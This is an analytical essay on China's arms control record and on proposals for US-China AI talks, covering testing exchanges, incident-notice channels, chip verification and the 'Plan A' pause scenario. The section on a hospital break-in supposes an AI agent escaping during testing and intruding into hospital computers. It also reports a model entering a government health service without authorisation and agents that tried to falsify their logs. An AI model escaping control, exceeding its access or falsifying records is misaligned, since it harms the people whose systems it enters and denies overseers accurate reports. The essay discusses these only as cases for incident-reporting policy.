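Chinese accounts vary with the audience. In 2016 Sha told a foreign interviewer that he had worked "hand in hand" with Thomas Graham, the American ambassador. Five years later, he told Chinese colleagues that threats of countermeasures were the only language the United States understood. He also said the test ban talks had given China time to finish its own tests. He may have changed his mind because relations had worsened, but he also had good reasons to appear cooperative to foreigners and tough at home.

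Liu's article also has gaps. He writes that the United States had cancelled many official dialogues but does not mention that China had suspended the nuclear consultations two months before the article appeared. He also says Gottemoeller has acknowledged China's constructive role in some multilateral nuclear forums, but he gets her former job wrong, so his summary of her views is not a safe substitute for her own words.

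Public accounts from the Chinese military are even rarer. Yao Yunzhu, who retired as a major general in 2016, worked on US-China defence relations at the Academy of Military Sciences and spoke publicly alongside Gottemoeller at a conference in 2013 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Understanding China's Nuclear Arsenal*, 2013), but she was best known as a scholar, not a negotiator. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* is unusual because it describes how Chinese officials reached decisions during the test ban talks. No similar account is known of the 2023 consultation or the AI talks, so outsiders can't tell whether Stewart's counterparts were unable to answer her questions, did not know the answers, or had orders not to give them.

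## Explanations of China's conduct tested against the cases

Former officials explain China's conduct mostly from the meetings they attended. Scholars have tried to explain the longer record, and their explanations lead to different predictions about when China will agree, what it will want in return and whether it will keep its word. The seven negotiations differ enough to test some of these predictions.

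| Case | From first approach to commitment | Forum | Chinese negotiators | Verification accepted | Linked issues | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | 3 years (1993 to 1996) | Conference in Geneva | Foreign Ministry ambassador, with military experts | Yes, monitoring and inspections | No first use, without success | Signed but not ratified; disputed US accusation about 2020 |
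| Missile and nuclear exports | About 4 years to the first written missile pledge (1988 to 1992), 10 more to a published control list | Bilateral | Foreign Ministry; premier and president for the main pledges | No inspection of Chinese exporters | Taiwan, satellite launches, nuclear cooperation | Sales of complete missiles stopped, parts and expertise continued |
| China's nuclear forces | No limit after 18 years | Bilateral, then a three-way declaration | Foreign Ministry director general; Xi in 2026 | No | Taiwan, missile defence | Suspended in 2024; new dialogue promised in 2026 |
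| Military channels | 17 months to the 2014 memoranda | Bilateral | Defence ministry | No | Taiwan | Meetings cancelled in 2022, resumed in 2024 |
| Commercial hacking | 16 months from the US charges to the pledge | Bilateral | Party's top security official, then Xi | No | Threat of US sanctions | Hacking fell, then returned |
| Autonomous weapons | No binding commitment after 12 years | Convention in Geneva | Foreign Ministry delegation | Not yet at issue | None clear | Two more years of talks |
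| AI | 1 year to the nuclear statement of 2024 | Bilateral | Department head in 2024, vice premier in 2026; Xi for the nuclear statement | No | Chip controls | Incident channel agreed but undefined |

China accepted inspection of its own military activities in only one of these cases, the test ban. The promises it made within a year and a half had no verification. A single case can refute a claim that China never does something, but seven cases are too few to establish a general rule.

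### A weaker power protecting its weapons programme

Wu Riqiang, a nuclear strategist at Tsinghua University, makes the fullest argument that China's weakness explains its conduct. In *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), he says that China, as the weaker party, developed its own arms control tradition, which relies on secrecy and puts building up its forces ahead of reassuring its rivals. If he is right, China should refuse limits that would fix its inferiority, and become more willing to negotiate as it grows more confident that its forces could survive an attack.

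The test ban is a difficult case for this argument. China signed the treaty even though, according to Wu's own shorter article, *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), it locked China's programme at a low technical level.

The test ban may have constrained China less than that suggests. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) cites a statement the Chinese government made in 1999, after an American congressional committee accused it of stealing warhead designs. The government said its scientists had mastered neutron bombs and smaller warheads by themselves in the 1970s and 1980s. But it had an obvious reason to say so, and its weapons scientists had argued before 1996 that they needed more tests. So the treaty probably constrained China enough to refute the claim that it never accepts a serious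 limit while it is behind.

By the public estimates that Wu cites, China's nuclear stockpile more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, but China became no more willing to accept a limit. Its conditions had hardened long before. In the early 1980s it wanted the superpowers to halve their arsenals, but by 1988, according to Gill and Medeiros, it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts. The size of the gap between China's arsenal and the superpowers' can't explain that change. The 2025 white paper, in the text carried by China Daily, calls China's nuclear policy the most "stable, consistent and predictable" of any nuclear power's, which is fair about no first use but not about the terms for joining talks.

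Wu replies that Chinese strategists still doubt whether enough of their weapons would survive, and that their beliefs have yet to catch up with their larger arsenal. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because any Chinese refusal can be explained by a continuing lack of confidence. UTS (2025), an Australian university's commentary on the white paper, reads it as mainly concerned with equalising deterrence with the United States. If so, China might negotiate once it reaches a certain level of strength, but no outsider knows what that level is.

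China's nuclear inferiority was also partly its own choice. In 1996 Alastair Iain Johnston argued in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* that China could already make its nuclear force two to three times larger. Hua (1998) replied that Johnston gave too little weight to China's shortage of money and technology. Even if Johnston was right, a government can keep a small force for decades and still refuse a treaty that would stop it from expanding that force later.

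Missile launch notifications are a better test than warhead limits of whether China's weakness explains its conduct, because they don't restrict the size of a force. China has agreed to exchange them with Russia, whose usable stockpile is about seven times as large as China's, but not with the United States. China's political relations with the two countries can probably explain this difference, but its weakness can't, because both have larger arsenals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* notes that Beijing refuses to separate nuclear issues from the rest of a relationship.

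### Avoiding isolation

Johnston's *Social States* studies Chinese diplomats in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000. It examines three ways taking part can change a government's conduct. The government may copy what others do, care about its standing among them, or become persuaded that they are right. If standing matters most, China should give way when it is nearly alone in its position and countries it cares about are watching, and resist when only the United States is pressing it.

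The last months of the test ban talks fit this explanation well. After France ended its nuclear tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had formally protested the environmental effects, and in July 1996 Jiang Zemin said publicly that he understood their concerns but saw no evidence of harm. When China announced its moratorium that month, it said it was acting partly in response to an appeal from the "vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states".

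Some of the pressure was financial. Japan suspended grant aid to China after the May 1995 test, and in August froze it for the rest of the year. Gill and Medeiros report suggestions that China called off a test that autumn partly to avoid losing more aid. After China stopped testing and signed the treaty, the two countries began negotiating Japanese loans worth about $5.3 billion. The Central Asian protests are better evidence that China cared about its image, because those countries had no comparable money to withhold.

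China's first arms control white paper is another example. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security body for Asia and the Pacific, encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policies. China issued the paper about three months later, although it contained little that was new.

China can tolerate isolation for a long time. In December 1995 it opposed a UN resolution urging a halt to nuclear tests, and carried out more tests the next year. American attempts to shame it into nuclear talks in 2020 failed, perhaps because few developing countries joined in. Abstaining on resolutions about autonomous weapons has not isolated it much, because Russia voted against them every time. Fear of isolation seems to keep China from being the last country to refuse, but it does not seem to make China agree early.

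A government in this position can also seek an agreement that requires little of it. *Deflective Cooperation*, Mantilla's study of Cold War talks on conventional weapons, argues that governments create weak, face-saving institutions when they disagree about a rule but face public pressure to produce one. China's proposal to ban only autonomous weapons with five unlikely features fits that pattern. The pattern also fits an older assessment, summarised in Nonproarchive's *China and Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), that Beijing wanted international respectability while staying free to expand its nuclear forces.

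### Learning through taking part

Johnston's idea of persuasion goes further, because it means officials come to believe in arms control. The American scholar Joseph Nye, whom Wu discusses in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, draws a related distinction. Simple learning is when a government finds better means to the same ends, while complex learning is when it reconsiders the ends themselves. If Chinese leaders had undergone complex learning, their commitments should have continued after the pressure that produced them ended, even when relations with Washington were bad.

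There is some evidence of new thinking. Zou Yunhua, the army officer who advised the test ban delegation, wrote in 1994 that a ban was "an inevitable development". Military experts led the drafting of the 1998 defence white paper, which Gill and Medeiros take as a possible sign that the army was growing more comfortable with openness. China has also gone 30 years without an acknowledged nuclear test.

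The same article contains better evidence for simple learning. The Foreign Ministry won the argument over the test ban by appealing to China's national interests, not to shared security. After the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, China cut port visits and officer exchanges first. It also stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register because the United States had listed arms exports to Taiwan there. Officials who had come to value openness for its own sake would have had less reason to reduce it in protest.

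Gallagher thinks progress came, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when the other nuclear powers seemed to be moving towards Chinese ideas. She doubts that it came from Chinese officials learning to think like Americans. She draws on Li Bin, a physicist and arms control scholar at Tsinghua, who says Americans think of security in terms of "threats" they can deter, while Chinese experts think of "challenges", including the danger of falling behind in a technology they do not understand. One way to meet such a challenge is to develop the technology, which also earns China a seat when other countries write the rules.

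Li's account fits military AI, where China both builds the weapons and wants a role in regulating them, but the same is true of the United States and most other countries with advanced armed forces. Gallagher's explanation fits exports less well. China ended new nuclear cooperation with Iran in 1997, even though the United States had not adopted Chinese ideas about arms sales or Taiwan.

### Restraint in exchange for something else

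Evan Medeiros's work on exports supports the simpler explanation that China exercises restraint in return for benefits. If so, it should make promises in response to American rewards or threats, and those promises should weaken when the reward loses its value or relations deteriorate.

The pattern is older than the missile talks of the 1990s. In October 1987 the Reagan administration stopped relaxing its controls on technology exports to China because China had sold Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. By March 1988 China had privately promised to end the sales if the United States lifted those restrictions. It then helped Iran build its own version of the missile, according to Gill and Medeiros.

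China's nuclear trade with Iran followed a similar course. China cancelled a research reactor in 1992, dropped the sale of two power reactors in 1995 and gave up a uranium conversion plant in 1997. The main American offer was to carry out the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement. But several Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their leaders had acted mainly to improve relations with Washington, since China's nuclear industry could already buy from Russia, France and Canada. They also described the power reactor sale as "suspended", while the Americans described it as halted. The Chinese wording left Beijing free to revive the sale if relations worsened.

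The test ban does not fit this explanation. China asked for a treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons, did not get one, and signed the ban anyway.

The record on commercial hacking is a test of whether pressure on China has lasting effects. State-backed theft resumed after the 2015 pledge, which suggests that China kept the pledge only while it faced the threat of sanctions. But visible intrusions had begun to fall before the pledge, so the threat may not have caused much of the decline.

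American pressure had a more lasting effect on exports of complete missiles. Complete missiles are hard to hide, whereas hackers can become more careful and companies can ship parts instead. Chinese companies also had satellite launches to protect, and officials could use new export laws to stop sales. None of this applied to stolen trade secrets, which remained valuable to Chinese companies whatever Washington did. The effect of pressure therefore seems to last when other governments can see a breach and some Chinese organisations come to benefit from compliance.

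### Talking in order to delay

If China negotiates mainly to gain time, it should make demands that it later drops, keep building while the talks continue, and settle once it has what it needs. Its conduct in the test ban talks fits all three predictions. Between June 1994 and July 1996 China carried out six nuclear tests, about twice its usual rate. It had never before tested twice a year for three years running. Gill and Medeiros note that it tested in July and August, outside its normal season, which suggests that the weapons scientists were in a hurry. In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and it soon dropped most of its main objections to the treaty.

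Not all those objections were tactical. After China gave up its demand for peaceful nuclear explosions, it kept fighting over the vote needed to start an inspection, and it won a rule that would protect it permanently. France's timing was similar. It broke its own moratorium for six final tests in 1995 and 1996, then signed the treaty on the same day as China, as Rebecca Johnson (2013) recounts in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*.

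Delay explains China's conduct from 1994 to 1996 well, but not most of the other cases. China's conduct on nuclear forces contradicts the idea that delay is its general method. If China had wanted to gain time, it could have accepted Trump's invitation in 2020 and talked for years while it built missile silos. Instead, it refused to attend, and in 2024 it suspended the consultations it had only just begun. The talks on autonomous weapons have dragged on since 2014, but Russia has done more than China to slow them.

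### Rival ministries and the military

Gill and Medeiros also argue that "China" often had no single position. In their account of the test ban, the army and the weapons laboratories wanted more tests, while the Foreign Ministry wanted to protect China's reputation. The leadership sided with the ministry, but it praised the soldiers and scientists at length in the statement announcing the moratorium. The split did not follow institutional lines exactly, since Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that China would not sign unconditionally.

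Export policy was less orderly. In the 1980s, one department of the Foreign Ministry had the draft guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime but, by one account, did not know that another department was discussing a missile sale to Saudi Arabia that would contravene them. Officials at Poly Technologies, the army's trading company, dismissed the ministry's worries about arms sales in general, saying that raising money for China's modernisation was their "number one mission" and that it was wrong to sacrifice it for foreign affairs.

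This explanation predicts gaps between what diplomats promise and what other agencies do, and quicker results when the top leader steps in. The export record shows both. It also fits the changes in Chinese hacking after Xi reorganised the military's cyber forces. But it is little help in predicting what a leader will decide. The evidence for it is also old, because Gill and Medeiros relied on interviews from the 1990s.

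### Explanations that the evidence cannot separate

Fear of isolation and a wish to delay both fit China's conduct at the end of the test ban talks. When China stopped testing, it was isolated and its scientists had finished the tests they considered most urgent. Minutes of the meetings where China's leaders made the decision might show which motive mattered more, but none are public.

A broken promise on exports could mean that Beijing cheated or that it failed to control its companies. American intelligence could trace a shipment to a Chinese firm more easily than it could establish whether a ministry had ordered it. Sanctions on the government make more sense if Beijing cheated, while help with licensing and customs makes more sense if it failed to control its companies.

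It is hard to tell whether China refuses to limit its nuclear forces because it is weak or because it distrusts the United States. A weak country might accept a limit if it trusted the United States, and a stronger country might still refuse if it did not. China's agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches suggests that distrust matters for risk reduction. There is no comparable evidence for limits, because China has never agreed with any country to cap its warheads.

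China's insistence on linking subjects is also ambiguous. China may raise Taiwan to win larger concessions in return for restraint, or because its leaders judge an agreement by the whole relationship with the United States, and American negotiators hear the same demand in either case.

### What the United States and the Soviet Union did when behind

Much of this conduct is ordinary for a great power that thinks it is behind. In 1967 the United States asked the Soviet Union to discuss limits on missile defence. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, refused, replying angrily that "defense is moral". Real negotiations began only when the Soviet Union was close to parity, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*. In 1972 the two countries signed agreements limiting both missile defences and long-range missiles.

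Soviet secrecy was at least as strict as China's. In those talks, Wu writes, the Soviet delegation supplied no data about its own weapons, so the negotiators used American figures and code names. When an American general showed a map of Soviet missile sites, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov took him aside and asked him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation were not cleared to see it. Chinese diplomats who could not answer American questions in 2023 may also have lacked clearance.

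American politicians also wanted to build up their forces before negotiating. John F. Kennedy said in 1960 that the country had to rebuild its strength before it could negotiate successfully with Moscow. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles in 1961, but satellites showed that it had between 10 and 25. The United States was well ahead, but Kennedy's mistaken belief that it was behind was enough to make him argue much as Chinese strategists do now.

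Washington has also used negotiations for show. During the same missile talks, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted to satisfy supporters of disarmament at home without making deep cuts. He suggested offering Moscow a more ambitious plan first and added a demand for on-site inspections that he knew Moscow would reject.

The Soviet Union agreed to a hotline with the United States in 1963, when it was still far behind in long-range missiles, whereas China has resisted a standing launch notice agreement with Washington even as its forces have grown. But the test ban China accepted in 1996, while it was behind, was stricter than the one Moscow accepted in 1963. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests and, in Wu's view, placed no substantive restriction on either superpower's weapons. China was later more cautious than Russia about ratifying the 1996 treaty. Bunn (1999)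 thought both countries were waiting for the US Senate to approve it. Russia eventually ratified without the United States, but China did not.

The United States once accepted a lower limit than its rival. The 1972 agreement allowed it 1,710 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union 2,347. Many Americans disliked the inequality, and Senator Henry Jackson got the Senate to require equal limits in future treaties. But the United States had no plans to deploy more missiles at the time, while the Soviet Union was adding about 200 a year, so the agreement restrained the Soviet Union more. The United States has never offered China a higher limit than its own. China's arsenal is growing fastest, so a cap today would mainly stop China's buildup.

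## Proposals for what AI talks with China should attempt

Most people who have published plans for the AI talks don't want to ask China for a limit yet. Several are Americans who wrote around the time of the May 2026 Beijing summit. They disagree mainly about whether the talks should ever lead to a binding agreement and what Washington should do about chips in the meantime. A smaller group wants the two governments to track nearly every advanced chip and slow AI development together.

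### Exchanging methods without bargaining

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. They would start with cyberattacks, AI assistance with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The governments would not trade concessions. One advantage of this approach is that a government has less reason to drop a precaution when relations worsen if it adopted that precaution for its own reasons.

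Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, because each already followed the policy. But Sullivan's account of more than a year of negotiation suggests that governments may bargain hard over a policy they already follow when they have to announce it together.

The plan's main weakness is its treatment of open models, which anyone can download. MacCarthy and Schonander would not press China to restrict them, because Beijing would suspect an attempt to hold back its companies and because Washington also encourages open models. But users can alter a downloaded model and remove its safeguards without the developer knowing, so comparing tests won't achieve Bessent's original aim for the talks if a company can still publish a model that fails the tests.

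Singer, giving his own views in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a similar dialogue about testing for extreme risks. He compares the tests to crash tests for cars, but notes that AI models change after release because developers update them and users discover new abilities. He wants American companies to advise the government on what it can safely share, and officials to remember that the companies have their own interests.

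His plan depends on Chinese experts having comparable information and being allowed to discuss it. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60 percent of the American companies, but none of the Chinese companies, published detailed information on novel risks. Chinese companies may tell their regulators more than they tell the public.

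The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also supports talks but advises Washington not to sign anything. It cites two arms treaties as warnings. In 1922 five naval powers limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest programmes in history. The institute thinks an AI treaty would carry both dangers, because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" and nobody could tell whether a programme obeyed the treaty.

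These examples don't justify a general rule against signing. Navies could count battleships, and Japan left openly, so a lack of measurable limits did not cause the naval treaty to fail. The 1972 ban had no inspections, which is a reason to want verification. The institute also praises the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow created by signing an agreement. Its advice is more convincing if it applies only to limits that nobody can check.

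### Whether a wider American lead would help

McGuire wants a dialogue confined to safety, combined with much tighter chip controls. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI. He thinks the American lead could grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington stopped Chinese companies from buying, renting and smuggling American chips, and from making their own with American tools. China might then fear American AI enough to accept an agreement that also placed modest limits on the United States.

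MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. But McGuire doesn't want Trump to seek an agreement yet, so the two plans would look similar for the first year or so.

Scott Alexander also argues, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that China could be willing to agree because it is losing the race to the United States and an enforced tie would be in its favour. McGuire's agreement would not create a tie, though, because it would come after the United States had widened its lead and would presumably preserve much of it. A China that was further behind might well refuse such an agreement even if it would accept one that closed the gap.

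The nuclear record is mostly evidence against McGuire's argument, since being far behind has never led China to accept a limit on its warheads. Kimmel thinks China is now racing for nuclear parity so that it won't have to negotiate while behind, and that this race is the closer parallel to AI.

Events in November 2026 partly supported McGuire. The American chip rule of 16 November closed one of the gaps he had criticised. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Two days later Xi greeted Trump with a hug at the airport, and the next day the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump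 as China's best option to contain chip row*). The pressure may have made Xi friendlier, but China announced no limit on its AI.

### What Chinese officials and a Caixin article propose

Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, has several times advised checking the brakes before setting off. In a June 2026 speech, he said AI must not grow wild and warned against an AI version of "Star Wars", according to the Chinese site TMTPost. In September he told Newsweek that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). He did not explain what would count as a brake or who would apply it.

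Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further in October, saying the two countries should not only guard against risks but also discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" (Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Trump is the main obstacle to this. On 29 September he said he did not plan to work with Xi on governing AI, because American companies might lose their lead, UDN reported. In November he also rejected global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

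In a November article in Caixin, Gilad Abiri points out that an incident notice is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments' next topic to be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. This goes further than Bessent's agenda of exchanging good practice, because it concerns developers' duties.

China might accept such a duty more easily than the United States would. Its Cyberspace Administration already assesses models before release, while the American government relies on agreements with the main companies. But a model could satisfy Chinese censors and still be very good at hacking, so the two governments would have to agree on what to test for.

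### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose an AI agent escapes onto the internet while an American company is testing it, breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, and locks the appointment system for three hours. Nobody is hurt, and the company discovers the break-in the next morning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports a similar incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise.

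California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some that involve loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers about 72 hours to report (GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*). Because these are state laws, state officials might learn of an incident before anyone in Washington who could contact Beijing does.

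If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital, Chinese rules would require it to be reported quickly as a serious incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments need domestic reporting systems before they can agree on when to notify each other. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh consider both countries' systems underdeveloped but propose setting up a channel anyway, because waiting for better systems could take too long.

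**The threshold for a notice.** *Incident reporting*, a short policy proposal, would require a notice in any of three cases:

- death or serious harm to more than one person
- losses above $200,000
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour

The hospital break-in would meet the third condition, but it would probably not count under Elmgren and Koh's definition, which requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access could itself be a trigger, which would make the break-in count as soon as the agent got in. A low threshold seems better at first, because officials would get used to exchanging notices before a serious emergency.

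Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. China's Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt military contacts more easily. The Defense Telephone Link would also be too slow, because officials need 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the current talks, so they would have to hand the work to other agencies or hire specialists.

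In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on the 1998 maritime agreement to recommend regular meetings on a narrow range of subjects. The meetings would help officials on both sides get to know each other, but the 1998 agreement had no emergency line, so the AI channel would still need one.

The hospital's engineers would need to know when the agent got in, which accounts and network addresses it used, what it changed and whether any copies were still running. The company could share this without handing over the model or revealing how it tests for dangerous abilities. VOA reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to falsify their logs, so the company's records might be wrong, and the engineers would have to compare them with the hospital's own.

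**Accident or attack.** Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Chinese investigators could check whether the intrusion ended when the company shut the agent down, whether the agent had also attacked unrelated targets, and whether it had searched for particular patients. It would also be reassuring if the United States notified China before the hospital reported the problem.

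None of this would be proof, because an intelligence agency could stage a malfunction and then send a notice about it. Elmgren and Koh want to keep arguments about blame out of the channel and deal with clearly hostile incidents elsewhere. But Chinese officials wouldn't know at first which kind of incident they faced. The channel could still pass on the technical facts immediately while more senior officials discussed the cause.

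| Step | Settled publicly by the two governments | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting at home | Nothing jointly | Whether companies must tell the national government, and how soon |
| Threshold | The channel is for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Recipient | There will be a direct channel | Which agencies will staff it, and at what hours |
| Technical detail | Nothing | What a notice must contain |
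| Accident or attack | Nothing | What evidence the sender should provide, and what happens next |

Bessent has also said that either government should be able to send a notice quickly, but the two governments have not published a deadline.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

In the hospital example, the American government learns about the agent from the company that built it. Governments usually know where their own nuclear weapons are, so they can at least make promises about them without asking a company.

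A bigger difference is that AI models, unlike warheads, can be copied. A thief who copies a model can make many more copies and run as many as the available chips allow, while the owner still has the original. A treaty can cap a country's missiles, but limiting each country to ten models would achieve little, because each model could run in thousands of copies and further training could give it new abilities. Once a company publishes a model openly, no government can recall every copy.

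Chips are easier to count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI depends on it. Governments could control where chips go or change their design to help with monitoring. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable approaches, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

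Counting chips wouldn't show what a company was using them for. A data centre could train a model to design medicines one month and a model to find software flaws the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to examine the work itself, which could expose company secrets and military research.

McGuire says no agreement with China could be verified. But he also expects that China would comply if it were far enough behind, because it would fear that superior American models could detect cheating. Both claims can be true only if a wider American lead would make verification possible. Even then, China would have only weaker models to check American compliance, so its leaders would have to rely on American honesty.

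Some useful agreements don't need inspectors. A hospital can compare an incident notice with the damage to its own computers, and a government can try out a testing method without knowing whether the other government uses it. A limit on AI training does need them, because a country could secretly ignore it and gain an advantage before anyone noticed.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such a limit is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Alexander, who wrote some of the text, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then use customer records to find existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that each country could inspect.

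In Alexander's summary, the main pause in AI training comes in the mid-2030s, rather than by 2029 as in Kimmel's account. Until then, the two countries would together raise a shared limit on AI abilities. They would stop when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, then spend roughly ten years making it safe. The 2029 pause may be an earlier stage that Alexander leaves out.

The planners think governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They calculate that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5 percent. But missing the same percentage in both countries would be more dangerous for the country with fewer chips. If the United States had 10 million chips and China had 1 million, the United States could hide 150,000, equal to 15 percent of China's total, while China could hide only 15,000. Chinese negotiators would therefore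 have more reason to worry about chips the inspectors missed.

Plan A answers one Chinese objection, that a pause would keep the United States ahead. Both countries would have the same ceiling, and the AI systems would be available to everyone. But the United States would have to give up its lead, which Trump has refused to risk even for more modest cooperation.

Beijing is also suspicious. When leading American AI companies proposed slowing down in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry accused their executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation, according to the Russian outlet The Insider, citing a Washington Post report.

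*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it makes computing power visible without setting out how the two governments would make decisions. For example, if Chinese inspectors thought a new American model was above the ceiling and the Americans disagreed, knowing where the chips were would not settle the dispute. One reader of the project's announcement argues that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to create dangerous AI on modest hardware. Defenders reply that the plan also tries to slow research into such methods.

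Even some supporters of a slowdown worry that an ineffective one could backfire. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that such a pause could use up political support and leave more computing power available for a faster surge in AI development afterwards.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop dangerous AI advances by restricting large training runs and some research. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

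### Whether chips can stay off the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander, like McGuire and Singer, want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. This idea has some support in China. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, said in May that leaving chip exports for separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

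Other Chinese officials see the two subjects as one. In September the minister of state security wrote that some countries were using the language of national security to restrict others' access to advanced AI, The Insider reports. The division of work in Washington gives these officials little reason to change their view. Bessent leads the AI talks, and his department helped draft the latest chip curbs, according to The Straits Times.

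Trump and Xi promised more AI cooperation three days after the new chip rule, so the two governments can evidently keep discussing AI during a dispute over chips. Such discussions may be enough to agree on incident notices and testing methods, which do not require either government to give up computing power.

Separation would not work for Plan A or any other agreement that limits computing power. China would have to tell American inspectors where its chips were, including any that its companies had smuggled in. It probably would not do so while Washington could use that information to enforce its export controls.
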